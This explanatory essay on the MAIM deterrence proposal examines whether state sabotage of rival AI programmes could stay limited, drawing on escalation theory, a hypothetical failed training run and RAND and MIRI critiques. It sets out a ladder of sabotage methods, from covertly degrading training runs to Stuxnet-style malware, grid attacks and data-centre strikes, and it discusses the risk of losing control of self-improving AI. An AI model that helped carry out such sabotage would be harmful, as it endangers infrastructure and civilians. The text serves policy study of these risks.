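# Attacks on AI development programmes: whether they would escalate, and what could keep them limited

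## What counts as an attack on an AI programme, and how conflicts widen

Some strategists expect that a state which falls behind in artificial intelligence (AI) will consider attacking the leader's AI programme, meaning the data centres, chips, models, staff and supporting systems that a state or company relies on to develop advanced AI. The best-known version of this idea comes from Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI). Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They think the leading AI powers are already in it. Barnett and Scher (2025) examine a similar world in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,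 a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. They count slower AI development and little need for cooperation between governments among its advantages, but they rate its risk of war as high and list escalation among its main drawbacks.

Much of the disagreement is about whether such an attack could stay narrow. An attack is narrow if the attacker intends only to disable an AI programme. Confinement is the broader hope that the whole conflict, including any retaliation, goes no further than disabling AI programmes.

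### The parts of a programme

Developers make an advanced AI model by running a very large calculation, the training run, on specialised chips. Barnett and Scher note that training at the frontier currently takes many thousands of these chips. The chips sit in data centres that need a great deal of electricity and cooling. The run produces the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Developers also rely on their staff and on what Barnett and Scher call algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make one developer's models better than another's.

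These parts are very different targets. A data centre is large and cannot move, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites could easily watch a government AI project in the American desert. Weights are a file, so copying them leaves the owner's copy working, and erasing them achieves little if a backup exists. Chips are hard to replace, but Taiwan is central to their production, so an attack on the chip supply could hit a third party's territory. It is also unclear how quickly a programme would recover. Barnett and Scher list the time needed to build a data centre, or to produce chips at home, among their open research questions.

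An attack aimed only at an AI programme may also damage other parts of the country. AI has both civilian and military uses, in fields such as finance, health care and defence. A data centre that trains a new model may also run software for hospitals or the army, and its power may come from the grid that supplies a city.

### Why a state might attack one

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons, the first of which is fear that the rival will succeed. A state with much better AI might gain weapons that let it subdue others while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Or it might break nuclear deterrence itself, for example by locating every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or by building a missile defence that works. Breaking deterrence would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and keep that position.

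The other reason is fear that the rival will lose control of a powerful AI system, which would endanger everyone, including states that had no part in building it. Both fears are strongest about fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little or no human work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an intelligence recursion. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think that a state that attempted this at full speed would probably lose control, and that leaders afraid of coming second might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. For comparison, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who set a limit of three in a million on the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the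 atmosphere.

An attack made for either reason would usually be preventive, meaning that it aims to stop a rival growing stronger later. A pre-emptive attack aims to forestall a strike that the attacker thinks is imminent. Writers on AI often use the words interchangeably, and *Superintelligence Strategy* uses both, but the difference affects how the victim is likely to respond. A government that pre-empts believes war is coming whatever it does, whereas one that attacks preventively could have waited. The victim of a preventive attack may have had no plan to attack anybody, and so has good reason to see itself as the injured party. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive. The nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union that the philosopher Bertrand Russell once proposed would also have been preventive, as would the attack on China's nuclear programme that the United States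 considered in the early 1960s.

MAIM's proponents hope that the threat of attack will deter rivals and make an attack unnecessary. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the act in dispute, such as wrecking a rival's ports if it builds a certain system. Deterrence by denial makes the rival expect that the system will never work. A threat to ruin the training run is mostly denial, although losing an expensive data centre is also a punishment. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues at the research institute RAND, found punishment less effective than denial when one side cares much more about the outcome than the other. The side with more at stake will endure more harm, and it may doubt that its opponent would accept the consequences of carrying out the threat. The study, produced for the US Air Force after a war game escalated in ways that surprised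 its controllers, recommended backing threats of punishment with a visible capacity for denial.

### Kinds of attack

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a range that starts with covert operations to degrade training runs and ends with physical attacks on data centres. With the steps between filled in, and ranked by how much open force the attacker uses, the range looks roughly like this:

1. Espionage, in which the intruder steals secrets or watches progress and damages nothing.
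2. Covert degradation, in which a run fails or yields a worse model and the owner may blame a bug.
3. A disabling cyberattack, in which systems stop working and the owner knows that somebody attacked.
4. Covert physical sabotage of equipment, supplies or power.
5. Violence against staff.
6. An open military strike on a data centre or a chip factory.

Espionage is not strictly an attack, but an owner who finds an intruder may be unable to tell spying from preparation for sabotage. The lower half of the list is also open to dispute. A secret killing of a scientist might enrage a public more than a missile that hits an empty building. *Understanding Escalation*, a second RAND study (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), includes human casualties among 15 factors that make an action more likely to provoke a stronger response, because deaths produce intense political reactions. The victim may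 well rank attacks differently from the attacker.

### What escalation is

RAND defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line which at least one participant considers significant. More violence therefore counts as escalation only if a participant believes the conflict has changed in kind. In the Second World War, the American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping grew from almost nothing until it had ruined Japan's economy, but no single sinking marked a new phase. Both governments saw the atomic bombing of Hiroshima as a new phase, although the first firebombing of Tokyo had caused more death and damage.

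Vertical escalation is a rise in intensity, such as the use of new weapons or attacks on new types of target. Horizontal escalation is a spread to new places or parties. RAND adds political escalation, in which a state adopts larger aims or drops its restraints on harming civilians. It warns that real actions seldom fit only one category, and that computer-network attacks, for example, could be all three at once.

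Strictly, a threshold is a line that both sides see as marking a more serious kind of conflict. The political scientist Richard Smoke called a similar idea a "saliency" in *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977). As Kirkus Reviews quotes him, an escalating action "crosses a saliency which defines the current limits of a war", and the actor cannot know its full consequences, in particular how the opponent's reaction may lead to more crossings. In *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, Kilgour and Zagare (2007) require that both sides have complete and accurate information about whether anyone has crossed a saliency, and that crossing it imply a substantial escalation. An army crossing a border meets both conditions. Covert degradation of a training run fails the first, since the attacker succeeds best when the victim doesn't notice it.

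A state can try to create a threshold by announcing a red line, an act that it says it will answer with force or sabotage. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the United States warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons, and he did not use them. Other limits arise without announcement, through what the economist Thomas Schelling called tacit bargaining.

### Kahn's ladder and its defects

Most people picture escalation as a ladder, an image that comes from *On Escalation* (1965) by the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. His ladder has 44 rungs and six thresholds. The Harvard Crimson (1965) summarised the lowest rung as an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and the highest as "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has. More than half of the rungs involve nuclear weapons. According to the magazine Prospect, Kahn had written in 1960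 as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable, but the peaceful end of the Cuban Missile Crisis two years later suggested that leaders could manage a confrontation step by step. He thought a state could keep a war limited through escalation dominance, an advantage at the higher levels of violence that leaves the enemy nothing to gain by escalating.

The objections to the ladder metaphor are serious. Morgan (2012), in *Dancing with the Bear*, notes that Kahn himself gave a whole chapter to its defects, including that Soviet leaders would probably not imagine the same ladder or attach the same importance to its rungs. Morgan adds that a ladder implies discrete steps, a shared view of where each side stands, and enough control over one's own forces to go up or down at will, and that wars don't reliably provide any of these. He also considers escalation dominance rarely attainable, because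 a cornered opponent usually finds some way to make the conflict more damaging. RAND objects that "you cannot fall up a ladder" and prefers the image of a climber crossing a treacherous slope, with the worst outcomes at the bottom.

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, calls for rivals to communicate their escalation ladders clearly. Publishing a ladder may help, but Kahn's critics show that the other side must also recognise the rungs and put them in the same order.

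Conflicts also face steady pressure towards the more violent end. Mazarr and colleagues, following Smoke, explain that widening a war generally improves one side's chances, which usually gives that side some reason to do it, and that a limit is hard to restore once broken. But the losses each step would bring, and fear of what the enemy will do next, are often enough to prevent it. In 1866 Prussia fought Austria for seven weeks and then, against the advice of its general staff, offered generous terms. Kilgour and Zagare, drawing on Smoke's account, attribute this restraint to a credible French threat to intervene if Prussia went further.

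Kilgour and Zagare also built a mathematical model. A challenger may start a conflict, and the defender may concede, reply in kind or escalate. The challenger may then escalate, and a defender that replied in kind gets a last chance to match. Under their assumptions about what each side wants, limited conflict never happens when both sides fully know each other's preferences, because either the challenger stays quiet or the defender gives in at once. Limited conflict occurs when the challenger is unsure of the defender's preferences. The challenger expects a concession, meets a limited reply instead, and holds back because it now expects the defender to match any escalation. This is mildly encouraging for keeping conflicts limited, but a large reservation is that the model assumes a line that both sides can see.

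### Three routes, and one failed training run

RAND distinguishes three ways in which a conflict escalates. In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a line to gain an advantage or send a signal. In the First World War, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of cutting off Britain's supplies, but this helped bring the United States into the war against it. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on purpose but doesn't realise that the other side will see the act as crossing a line. In 1995, NATO planners fired cruise missiles at an air-defence target in Bosnia only because the missiles suited the task, but Serb leaders saw the use of a new weapon as a major escalation. Accidental escalation begins with something nobody in charge intended. In August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake, British bombers raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed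 to Germany's decision to bomb British cities.

A hypothetical incident shows how the routes differ. A company in country A is three months into training its most capable model when the run fails. Its engineers find that someone has been inside the network, and A's intelligence service suspects country B.

In the deliberate case, B's leaders order the sabotage knowing that A will treat it as serious. The company restarts from a saved copy within weeks. B has gained little, so it disables the entire data centre. A replies by disabling two of B's, one of them in a third country where B rents space. The conflict has grown vertically, from one run to whole facilities, and horizontally, onto a third state's soil. Leaders chose each step after weighing the consequences. The remedy for this kind of escalation is deterrence, so A needed to convince B beforehand that a second attack would fail or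 do B more harm than good.

On the inadvertent route, B's leaders give the same order, but they believe that spoiling a commercial training run is nowhere near serious enough for A to fight over. They do not know that A's armed forces keep part of their command software in the same data centre. A's generals see an intruder in a military system, conclude that B is preparing for war and put their forces on alert. B, which thinks it has done something minor, reads the alert as a sign that A is about to strike. Two of the 15 factors that Mazarr and colleagues list are present: a threat to command and control, and an action that looks like the prelude to a wider offensive. A threat of punishment could not have prevented this, because B did not realise that it was near a line. A would have had to say where the line was, which would have revealed what it kept in the data centre. RAND recognises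 that governments dislike announcing their own weak points.

Escalation can start by accident, even if B never orders an attack. B may intend only to spy, but its faulty software could crash A's run, spread to a power company's controls and black out a city. Careful testing and tight discipline over B's own operators might prevent this. Alternatively, an ordinary hardware fault could stop the run while B's spies happen to be in the network, and A could retaliate for sabotage that never took place. Something similar happened in August 1964, when two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin spent hours defending themselves against attacks that historians now know did not happen, and the United States bombed North Vietnam in response.

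In every version, A's engineers start with the same evidence, a failed run and traces of an intruder. Attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack, might lead them to B, but it would not show what B intended, and the right response depends on that intent. The remedies can also work against each other. RAND warns that measures to deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely, while gestures meant to prevent misunderstanding may convince an aggressive opponent that it can push harder. HCSS, a Dutch institute for strategic studies, observes that once a crisis has begun, however it started, not losing becomes a goal in itself.

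How much weight the two unintended routes deserve is disputed. An analysis from the MIT Center for International Studies argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. That is a good reason to doubt that one software fault could start a war by itself. It is a weaker argument against the inadvertent route, in which leaders authorise every step but misjudge how the other side will see it. For example, leaders on both sides made deliberate decisions before China entered the Korean War in 1950, but Beijing's attempt to warn Washington was too subtle, and Beijing did not realise that Washington had missed the message.

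The rival positions on attacking AI programmes differ on four questions. The first is how much is at stake. Mazarr and colleagues single out the belief that one's own survival is at risk as especially dangerous, and both fears about AI are of that sort, so the restraint that governments have shown over smaller matters may not carry over. It is also unclear whether a rising state could ever reassure its rivals, because it cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength (the commitment problem). The second is whether states can verify what a rival is building and what an attacker has done. Barnett and Scher think a standoff based on sabotage needs AI projects secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for foreign governments to monitor and disrupt. The third is where the thresholds lie, and whether the loss of a training run, a data centre or a scientist would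 cross one. The fourth is whether both sides could recognise a limit confining attacks to AI programmes while the attacks were going on, given that the buildings, the power supply and some of the software also serve other purposes.

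## The case that sabotage can be kept narrow

Hendrycks and colleagues think a fight over AI could stay fairly contained. In their view, a state can stop a rival from building superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) by making one project fail, without having to defeat the rival. Large AI projects are easy to sabotage, so the attacker can use little force. The victim then has less reason to hit back hard, because it keeps its cities, its army and most of its economy. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes several measures to make this outcome more likely, many of them modelled on Cold War policies.

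### Why MAIM may already exist

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM needs no treaty, because it follows from incentives and abilities that states already have, and governments only have to recognise their position. Rivals have reason to fear the leading state's project, and sabotage is relatively easy. The leading state should therefore expect its rivals to disable any aggressive bid for dominance before it succeeds.

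The case for narrow sabotage depends largely on whether sabotage is easy. In an interview that Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025) published as *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks called the United States "basically an open book" on AI. He thought China could read the leading American companies' internal messages and pressure some of their researchers through relatives in China. He argued that keeping a superpower out would take many years, and that the necessary staff restrictions would make the companies less competitive. Physical protection is no easier. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and they estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build.

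A game model gives some support to the claim that MAIM could arise by default, without states planning it. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China, in which each does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium, the outcome that neither side can improve on by changing only its own policy, is mutual sabotage. This result is less reassuring about what would happen next, because deterrence should make sabotage rare, whereas both states in the model adopt it as their policy. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry more intense and less stable.

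Hendrycks also offers a precedent in the restraint that China and the United States show over each other's power grids. He told Frazier and colleagues that China could take down an American grid without great difficulty, but that the United States would probably do the same in return. The two economies depend on each other too much for either side to want that. He sees MAIM as another case of rivals who hold back because both are vulnerable. The comparison is useful but inexact, because restraint over power grids lasts as long as neither side attacks, while MAIM requires a state to be willing to attack first if it sees a dangerous project.

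It is also doubtful whether governments see their situation this way yet. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a description of the present, but soon after its release Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later. He didn't think China was paying attention to the idea. Both statements could be true if AI programmes are already vulnerable to sabotage but governments don't yet realise it. The prospect of sabotage can't deter leaders until they have thought about it.

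More recent evidence on China is mixed. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He finds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, is moving up Beijing's list of priorities. But it is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never be. American and Chinese leaders did at least discuss AI in Beijing in May 2026, and they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

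Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the MAIM argument into three premises. He gives a probability of about 70 per cent to the first, which is roughly that China will come to see an American superintelligence as a threat to its own power. He expects China's awareness to grow considerably, but one of his reasons for doubt is that nuclear deterrence may survive even superintelligence. States can keep their nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an attempt to block every missile with miniature drones might still leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. If Beijing trusted its nuclear deterrent to survive, it would have less reason for sabotage.

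### Disabling a project instead of avenging an attack

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Hendrycks grants that the two differ in many ways. The most important difference is timing. A state under MAD retaliates after it has been attacked, which punishes the enemy but saves nobody, whereas a state under MAIM acts before the dangerous system is finished, to prevent the harm it fears.

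This difference supports the case for confinement. A leader whose capital is already in ruins gains little by killing millions in return, so strategists worried for decades about whether anyone would believe a threat to do it. A threat to spoil a training run is easier to believe, because carrying it out does the attacker some good and may kill nobody. The victim also has less to avenge and can still compete in other areas, among which Hendrycks mentions robotics, chip-making and drones. He also thinks states might later accept superintelligence if its builders clearly shared the benefits or several countries developed it together.

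An attacker that acts early has to judge a project that has not yet hurt anyone. It may wreck something harmless and give the victim a real grievance, but if it waits too long, the project may succeed.

Sabotage must also be very reliable to deter a state if the prize is large. Suppose, for illustration, that dominance would be worth 50 times what the project costs. A state that cared only about its expected gain would go ahead if it had more than a 2 per cent chance of escaping sabotage. One attack with a 70 per cent chance of success would leave it a 30 per cent chance of escape. Three such attacks, if their chances were independent, would still leave 2.7 per cent, and a fourth would leave less than 1 per cent, so deterring the state would take four. MAIM's supporters can reply that real leaders also fear wasted years and further retaliation, which would make them easier to deter. But if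 deterrence depends on repeated attacks, each one adds to the risk that the conflict will widen.

### The ladder, stage by stage

The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* has five stages. An attacker would normally move up when the quieter methods had failed.

The lowest stage is espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and how far it has got, which also tells them what they would have to disable. Governments are used to being spied on and usually respond with arrests and expulsions. A spy who only copies files leaves the project running, so the next stage begins when an attacker does damage.

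Covert sabotage crosses that threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges before researchers exposed it in 2010. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the owner of a sabotaged run may never be sure what went wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues count this uncertainty as an advantage because it limits the diplomatic fallout. A government that only suspects sabotage can stay silent and so avoid public demands for revenge.

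The next threshold is visibility. An overt cyberattack disrupts a data centre or a nearby power plant in a way that the owner cannot miss, and the victim's leaders may then have to explain themselves to their own public. Still, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that disabling a power plant would be much less escalatory than a missile strike, although he added that it would be "much more irritating" if the plant also served cities.

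Physical attack means using armed force on another state's territory, probably with some risk to life. Hendrycks described such a strike as extremely escalatory and "pretty needless", because cheaper ways of stopping a project exist. In the paper, he and his co-authors also think it is probably unnecessary, but they keep it on the ladder because some leaders may decide that letting a rival dominate or destroy the world would be worse.

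The top stage of the ladder is broader hostilities, in which states may climb escalation ladders that already exist between them or threaten assets unrelated to AI. This stage is awkward for the view that sabotage can be kept narrow, because confinement has failed by then. The ladder includes it because a state might protect its data centres against every lower stage, and its rivals would then need another threat. Part of the lower stages' deterrent power may therefore come from the threat of broader hostilities.

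The ladder also explains why a plan for avoiding war includes advice to spend more on spying and on cyberattacks against AI projects. A state that can stop a project quietly does not need to use missiles. But a government with cheap, deniable tools may use them more often, perhaps against projects it would never have attacked with missiles.

### How each measure should prevent widening

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know about it and know that the other knows. This should prevent inadvertent escalation. Suppose an overt cyberattack shuts down one of country A's data centres. If A's leaders already know that country B would answer a bid for AI dominance with such attacks, they can take the shutdown as a response to one project. Without that knowledge, they may see it as the first move in a war. B could announce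 the policy and still deny any particular act, so making the policy public need not rule out covert sabotage. But denial would make it harder for A to tell a warning about its AI project from ordinary hostility.

Building data centres in remote places should limit the harm from an attack. Hendrycks takes this idea from "city avoidance", a Cold War shift towards aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of cities. The superpowers also put missile silos far from large populations. An attack on a data centre alone in a desert is less likely to kill civilians, and a leader whose civilians are safe is under less pressure to retaliate. Distance may not be enough if the data centre draws its electricity from a city's grid, because an attacker would still have a reason to black out the city. The measure therefore works best if the site has its own power supply.

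Under the proposal, states would also avoid hardening their data centres, for instance by putting them in bunkers. This resembles the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their defences against each other's missiles very small. If one side had been able to shoot down a retaliatory strike, it might have been tempted to attack first, and the other side would have built more missiles to get through. Leaving data centres exposed should similarly reduce the pressure to attack early. A rival that knows it can disable the project at any time can wait, and it needs little force when it does act. But if it sees a bunker going up, it must attack before the bunker is finished or accept that only heavier weapons will work afterwards.

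This is one of the harder measures to get a government to accept, because it means deliberately leaving some of its most valuable buildings exposed. The precedent, the ABM Treaty, also did not last. The United States withdrew from it in 2002 so that it could build missile defences. Exposed buildings would also be vulnerable to others, including the terrorists and criminals Barnett and Scher worry about.

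States should also learn to tell destabilising projects from ordinary AI services. This would protect data centres that only run consumer products, and it would give the owner of a suspect project a way to avoid attack. A threat is a weak deterrent if the target expects to be attacked whatever it does. A state that knows it can sell chatbots and medical software undisturbed has something to lose by starting a race for superintelligence.

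Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he doesn't expect superpowers to sabotage each other over AI that could help make biological weapons, because such weapons mainly help weaker actors and both superpowers would want to keep them from spreading. He thinks AI that could undermine nuclear deterrence would be more destabilising. This distinction leaves far fewer targets than if all advanced AI counted. But the same general-purpose model might serve both harmless and dangerous purposes, so it may be easier to distinguish between uses than between data centres.

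Inspections should let states draw such distinctions without relying on spies. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Hendrycks argues that rivals are sometimes safer when they keep fewer secrets, and that very strong security around AI projects could be destabilising. The treaty's history suggests that governments can be slow to accept this argument. President Eisenhower proposed such flights in 1955, but Soviet leaders refused, and governments signed a treaty only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

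Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that AI systems could do the inspecting. An AI inspector might examine a developer's code and give the other state only simple answers, such as whether a forbidden kind of training was going on. The developer could then show that it was following the rules without revealing its methods. Hendrycks and colleagues think inspections could keep conflict "confined to the disabling of AI development programs". An inspection that found nothing alarming would remove the reason to attack, and one that identified a single dangerous project would let the attacker leave the others alone. After an attack, another inspection could confirm that the work had stopped, which would give the attacker a reason to stop too. This assumes that the inspections are accurate and that both sides still allow them during a crisis.

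Rivals could go further and agree on a joint off-switch, a way to shut down each other's dangerous projects. A state frightened by a rival's project could then stop it without breaking into a network or firing a weapon. The shutdown could be reversible, so a false alarm would delay a project instead of destroying a building. Each state would have to accept the risk that its rival might use the switch for other purposes, such as gaining an advantage in a trade dispute.

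The remaining measure is to keep large stocks of AI chips away from reckless actors, for example by preventing smuggling. A shared escalation ladder does little good if some of those able to build dangerous AI are indifferent to the consequences. If fewer governments held these chips, there would be fewer whose intentions others had to guess, and those that remained would have a lot to lose in a war. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that the major powers will themselves be cautious. That seems fairly optimistic, since they also predict that leaders might run a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid coming second.

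These measures also weaken the claim that MAIM can work without negotiation. Mutual vulnerability may well exist without any agreement, and a government could choose remote sites and publish an escalation ladder on its own. But the more ambitious protections, such as inspections and joint off-switches, need both sides to cooperate, and a state that unilaterally leaves its data centres exposed has no assurance that its rival will do the same. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers.

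### Preparing for the decision to intervene

Stokes writes from the perspective of one possible attacker, the United States. His report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and it covers four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. CNAS recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to rehearse deciding when and how they would step in to keep China from building AGI.

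Such an exercise could help keep an attack narrow. Officials would have to decide in calm conditions what evidence would justify each kind of action, and they might discover that a facility they meant to disable also supports something China would fight to protect. According to press accounts of an online event in September 2026, Stokes said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. His report also calls for a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Without such tracking, planners would have trouble knowing which phase they were in.

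Stokes warns that the phases could blur together if AGI turns out to be neither a discrete event nor an observable one, which would complicate any plan that depends on attacking at the right moment. He is also more sceptical than Hendrycks and colleagues about how much a country would gain by building AGI. He argues that it would still have to turn AGI into wealth, military power or influence, and that sometimes this could prove unworkable. If leaders believed that, they would have less reason to risk an attack. He also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, which would let it catch up without disabling anything.

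The report also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI. These matter for keeping sabotage limited because China would learn nothing from a private American exercise. The exercise might give Washington a clear idea of what separates a limited cyberattack from the start of a war, while Beijing still held a different view.

Stokes seems to agree with Hendrycks that cyberattacks are less dangerous than bombing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Press accounts also say he called bombing a major threshold that the United States and China have not crossed. The wording is uncertain, because a reader who looked for several of the press quotations, including the one about bombing, could not find them in the report. Even if the wording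 is right, "might not" is a modest claim, and a president deciding whether to approve a cyberattack on China would want to know how likely large-scale retaliation was.

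## The case that sabotage would spread, and the replies

Critics of MAIM worry that the threat of sabotage would fail to deter anyone, and that sabotage itself could start a wider war. The two worries are connected, because an attacker whose first small attacks don't work has to choose between giving up and escalating.

Three critiques appeared in March and April 2025. The earliest was *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) wrote for RAND. Mueller and Mazarr had also worked on RAND's studies of escalation. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, answered all three that September in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits.

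### Too many targets and no clear moment to strike

The RAND critics doubt that a state could carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr later summarised their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A rival that knows this may ignore the threat. If the attacker tried anyway, the victim would see strikes all over its territory and could easily take them for the start of a general war.

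Hendrycks and Khoja think the attacker's job is much easier, because AI projects are poorly protected and developers could not fix that quickly. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

Their reply is convincing for a single project. If a rival is training one dangerous model in one huge data centre, the attacker has one main target and several ways to reach it without missiles. The attacker would face hundreds of targets only if it wanted to keep a whole country from getting advanced AI. But an attempt to stop one project can grow into that larger campaign, because a company that loses a data centre may move its work to another, and the attacker must then attack that one too or give up. The RAND objection therefore applies more to repeated attacks than to a first one.

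The same critics argue that nobody will know when to attack. Superintelligence has no obvious threshold, and intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war. Each government would therefore watch the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity and would probably misread some of what it saw. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Waiting for better evidence would also be dangerous, because a state that built a superintelligence could use it to block any later attack.

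Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side plans to strike first.

Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, raised the difficulty of observing a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they deny that MAIM is to blame. In their view, any race to superintelligence would frighten the states that were losing it, and escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

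Much of the danger does come from the race. A government that fears a rival's AI will spy on it whether or not anybody has written a doctrine. But if a doctrine leads officials to expect to order sabotage at short notice, they will want access to the rival's networks well in advance. A rival that discovers this access cannot tell whether it is part of a contingency plan or preparation for an attack next week. This part of the RAND argument still holds, although a clear statement of what would trigger an attack might make the discovery less alarming.

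### When stopping costs as much as suffering an attack

The RAND critics also doubt that a credible threat of sabotage would change a rival's mind. To comply, the rival would have to halt its AI development. If that loss is about as great as losing the programme to sabotage, the rival might as well keep going and hope to avoid it.

Suppose again that the programme is worth 1, dominance is worth 50, and a state that goes ahead has a 10 per cent chance of escaping sabotage. If the state stops, it loses 1. If it goes ahead, it gains 50 one time in ten and loses 1 the other nine times, for an average gain of 4.1, so going ahead is better. To reverse this, the attacker would have to add further harm worth nearly 6. Since the whole programme is worth only 1, the attacker would have to destroy things outside it.

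A formal model of the race to AGI, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), identifies a related weakness. In the model's nuclear standoff, a state strikes first only if the value of winning is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the fixed cost of acting. The larger D is, the more valuable winning has to be. In the AGI race, D drops out because a state that waits is no safer from an AI catastrophe, since its rival will run the same risk anyway. Fear of losing control therefore doesn't deter either state. The threat of sabotage might, since a state can avoid sabotage by waiting, but only if being sabotaged would harm it more than waiting would.

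Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a rival presses on. Threats aimed at especially risky methods, above all fully automated research, may push the rival towards safer ones. The rival must also divert money from research to protection. If it still refuses to negotiate after several rounds of sabotage, other states will at least know what it intends. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect a state to go this far if it knows how its rivals would respond.

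They could also have challenged the claim that the losses are equal, since a state that gives up its bid for dominance can keep its ordinary AI services. Suppose the loss from stopping is only 0.2 in the example above. Sabotage alone would then deter the state if its chance of escape were below about 1.6 per cent, but at a 10 per cent chance the attacker would still need to threaten extra harm of almost 5. The RAND objection is therefore too strong if sabotage is nearly certain to work, but otherwise it holds, and the missing deterrent has to come from outside the AI programme.

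### Seven conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reached a similar conclusion more systematically. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he drew partly on Mazarr's earlier work to list seven conditions that a deterrent threat should meet, and found difficulties with all of them.

| Condition | The difficulty for MAIM, according to Abecassis |
|---|---|
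| The rival cannot take the unwanted step without crossing the red line | Progress is gradual and general, so a model built to write software may also be good at AI research |
| The threatening state can monitor the red line | Even developers cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and foreign governments know less |
| It can communicate the line clearly | *Superintelligence Strategy* does not define a destabilising project precisely |
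| It is able to carry out the threat | Sabotage would probably slow a project without stopping it |
| It is willing to carry out the threat | Open attacks would bring large diplomatic costs and a risk of escalation |
| The threatened harm outweighs the likely gain | The prize may be lasting global dominance |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Fear, ambition or domestic politics may lead its leaders to take extreme risks |

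Abecassis thinks the main difficulty is the lack of clear red lines that a rival can monitor. He is less pessimistic about willingness, because an attacker could show its determination by starting with small attacks. He also accepts that cautious leaders might hesitate to gamble a huge investment even when the odds favoured it.

He also finds a circular argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which expects the threat of sabotage to win inspections. A state needs a way to monitor a red line before it can threaten anyone over it, and without inspections it may not have one. It could demand inspections by threatening something else, such as AI projects that endanger nobody or assets unrelated to AI, but that would widen the conflict before anyone had identified a dangerous project.

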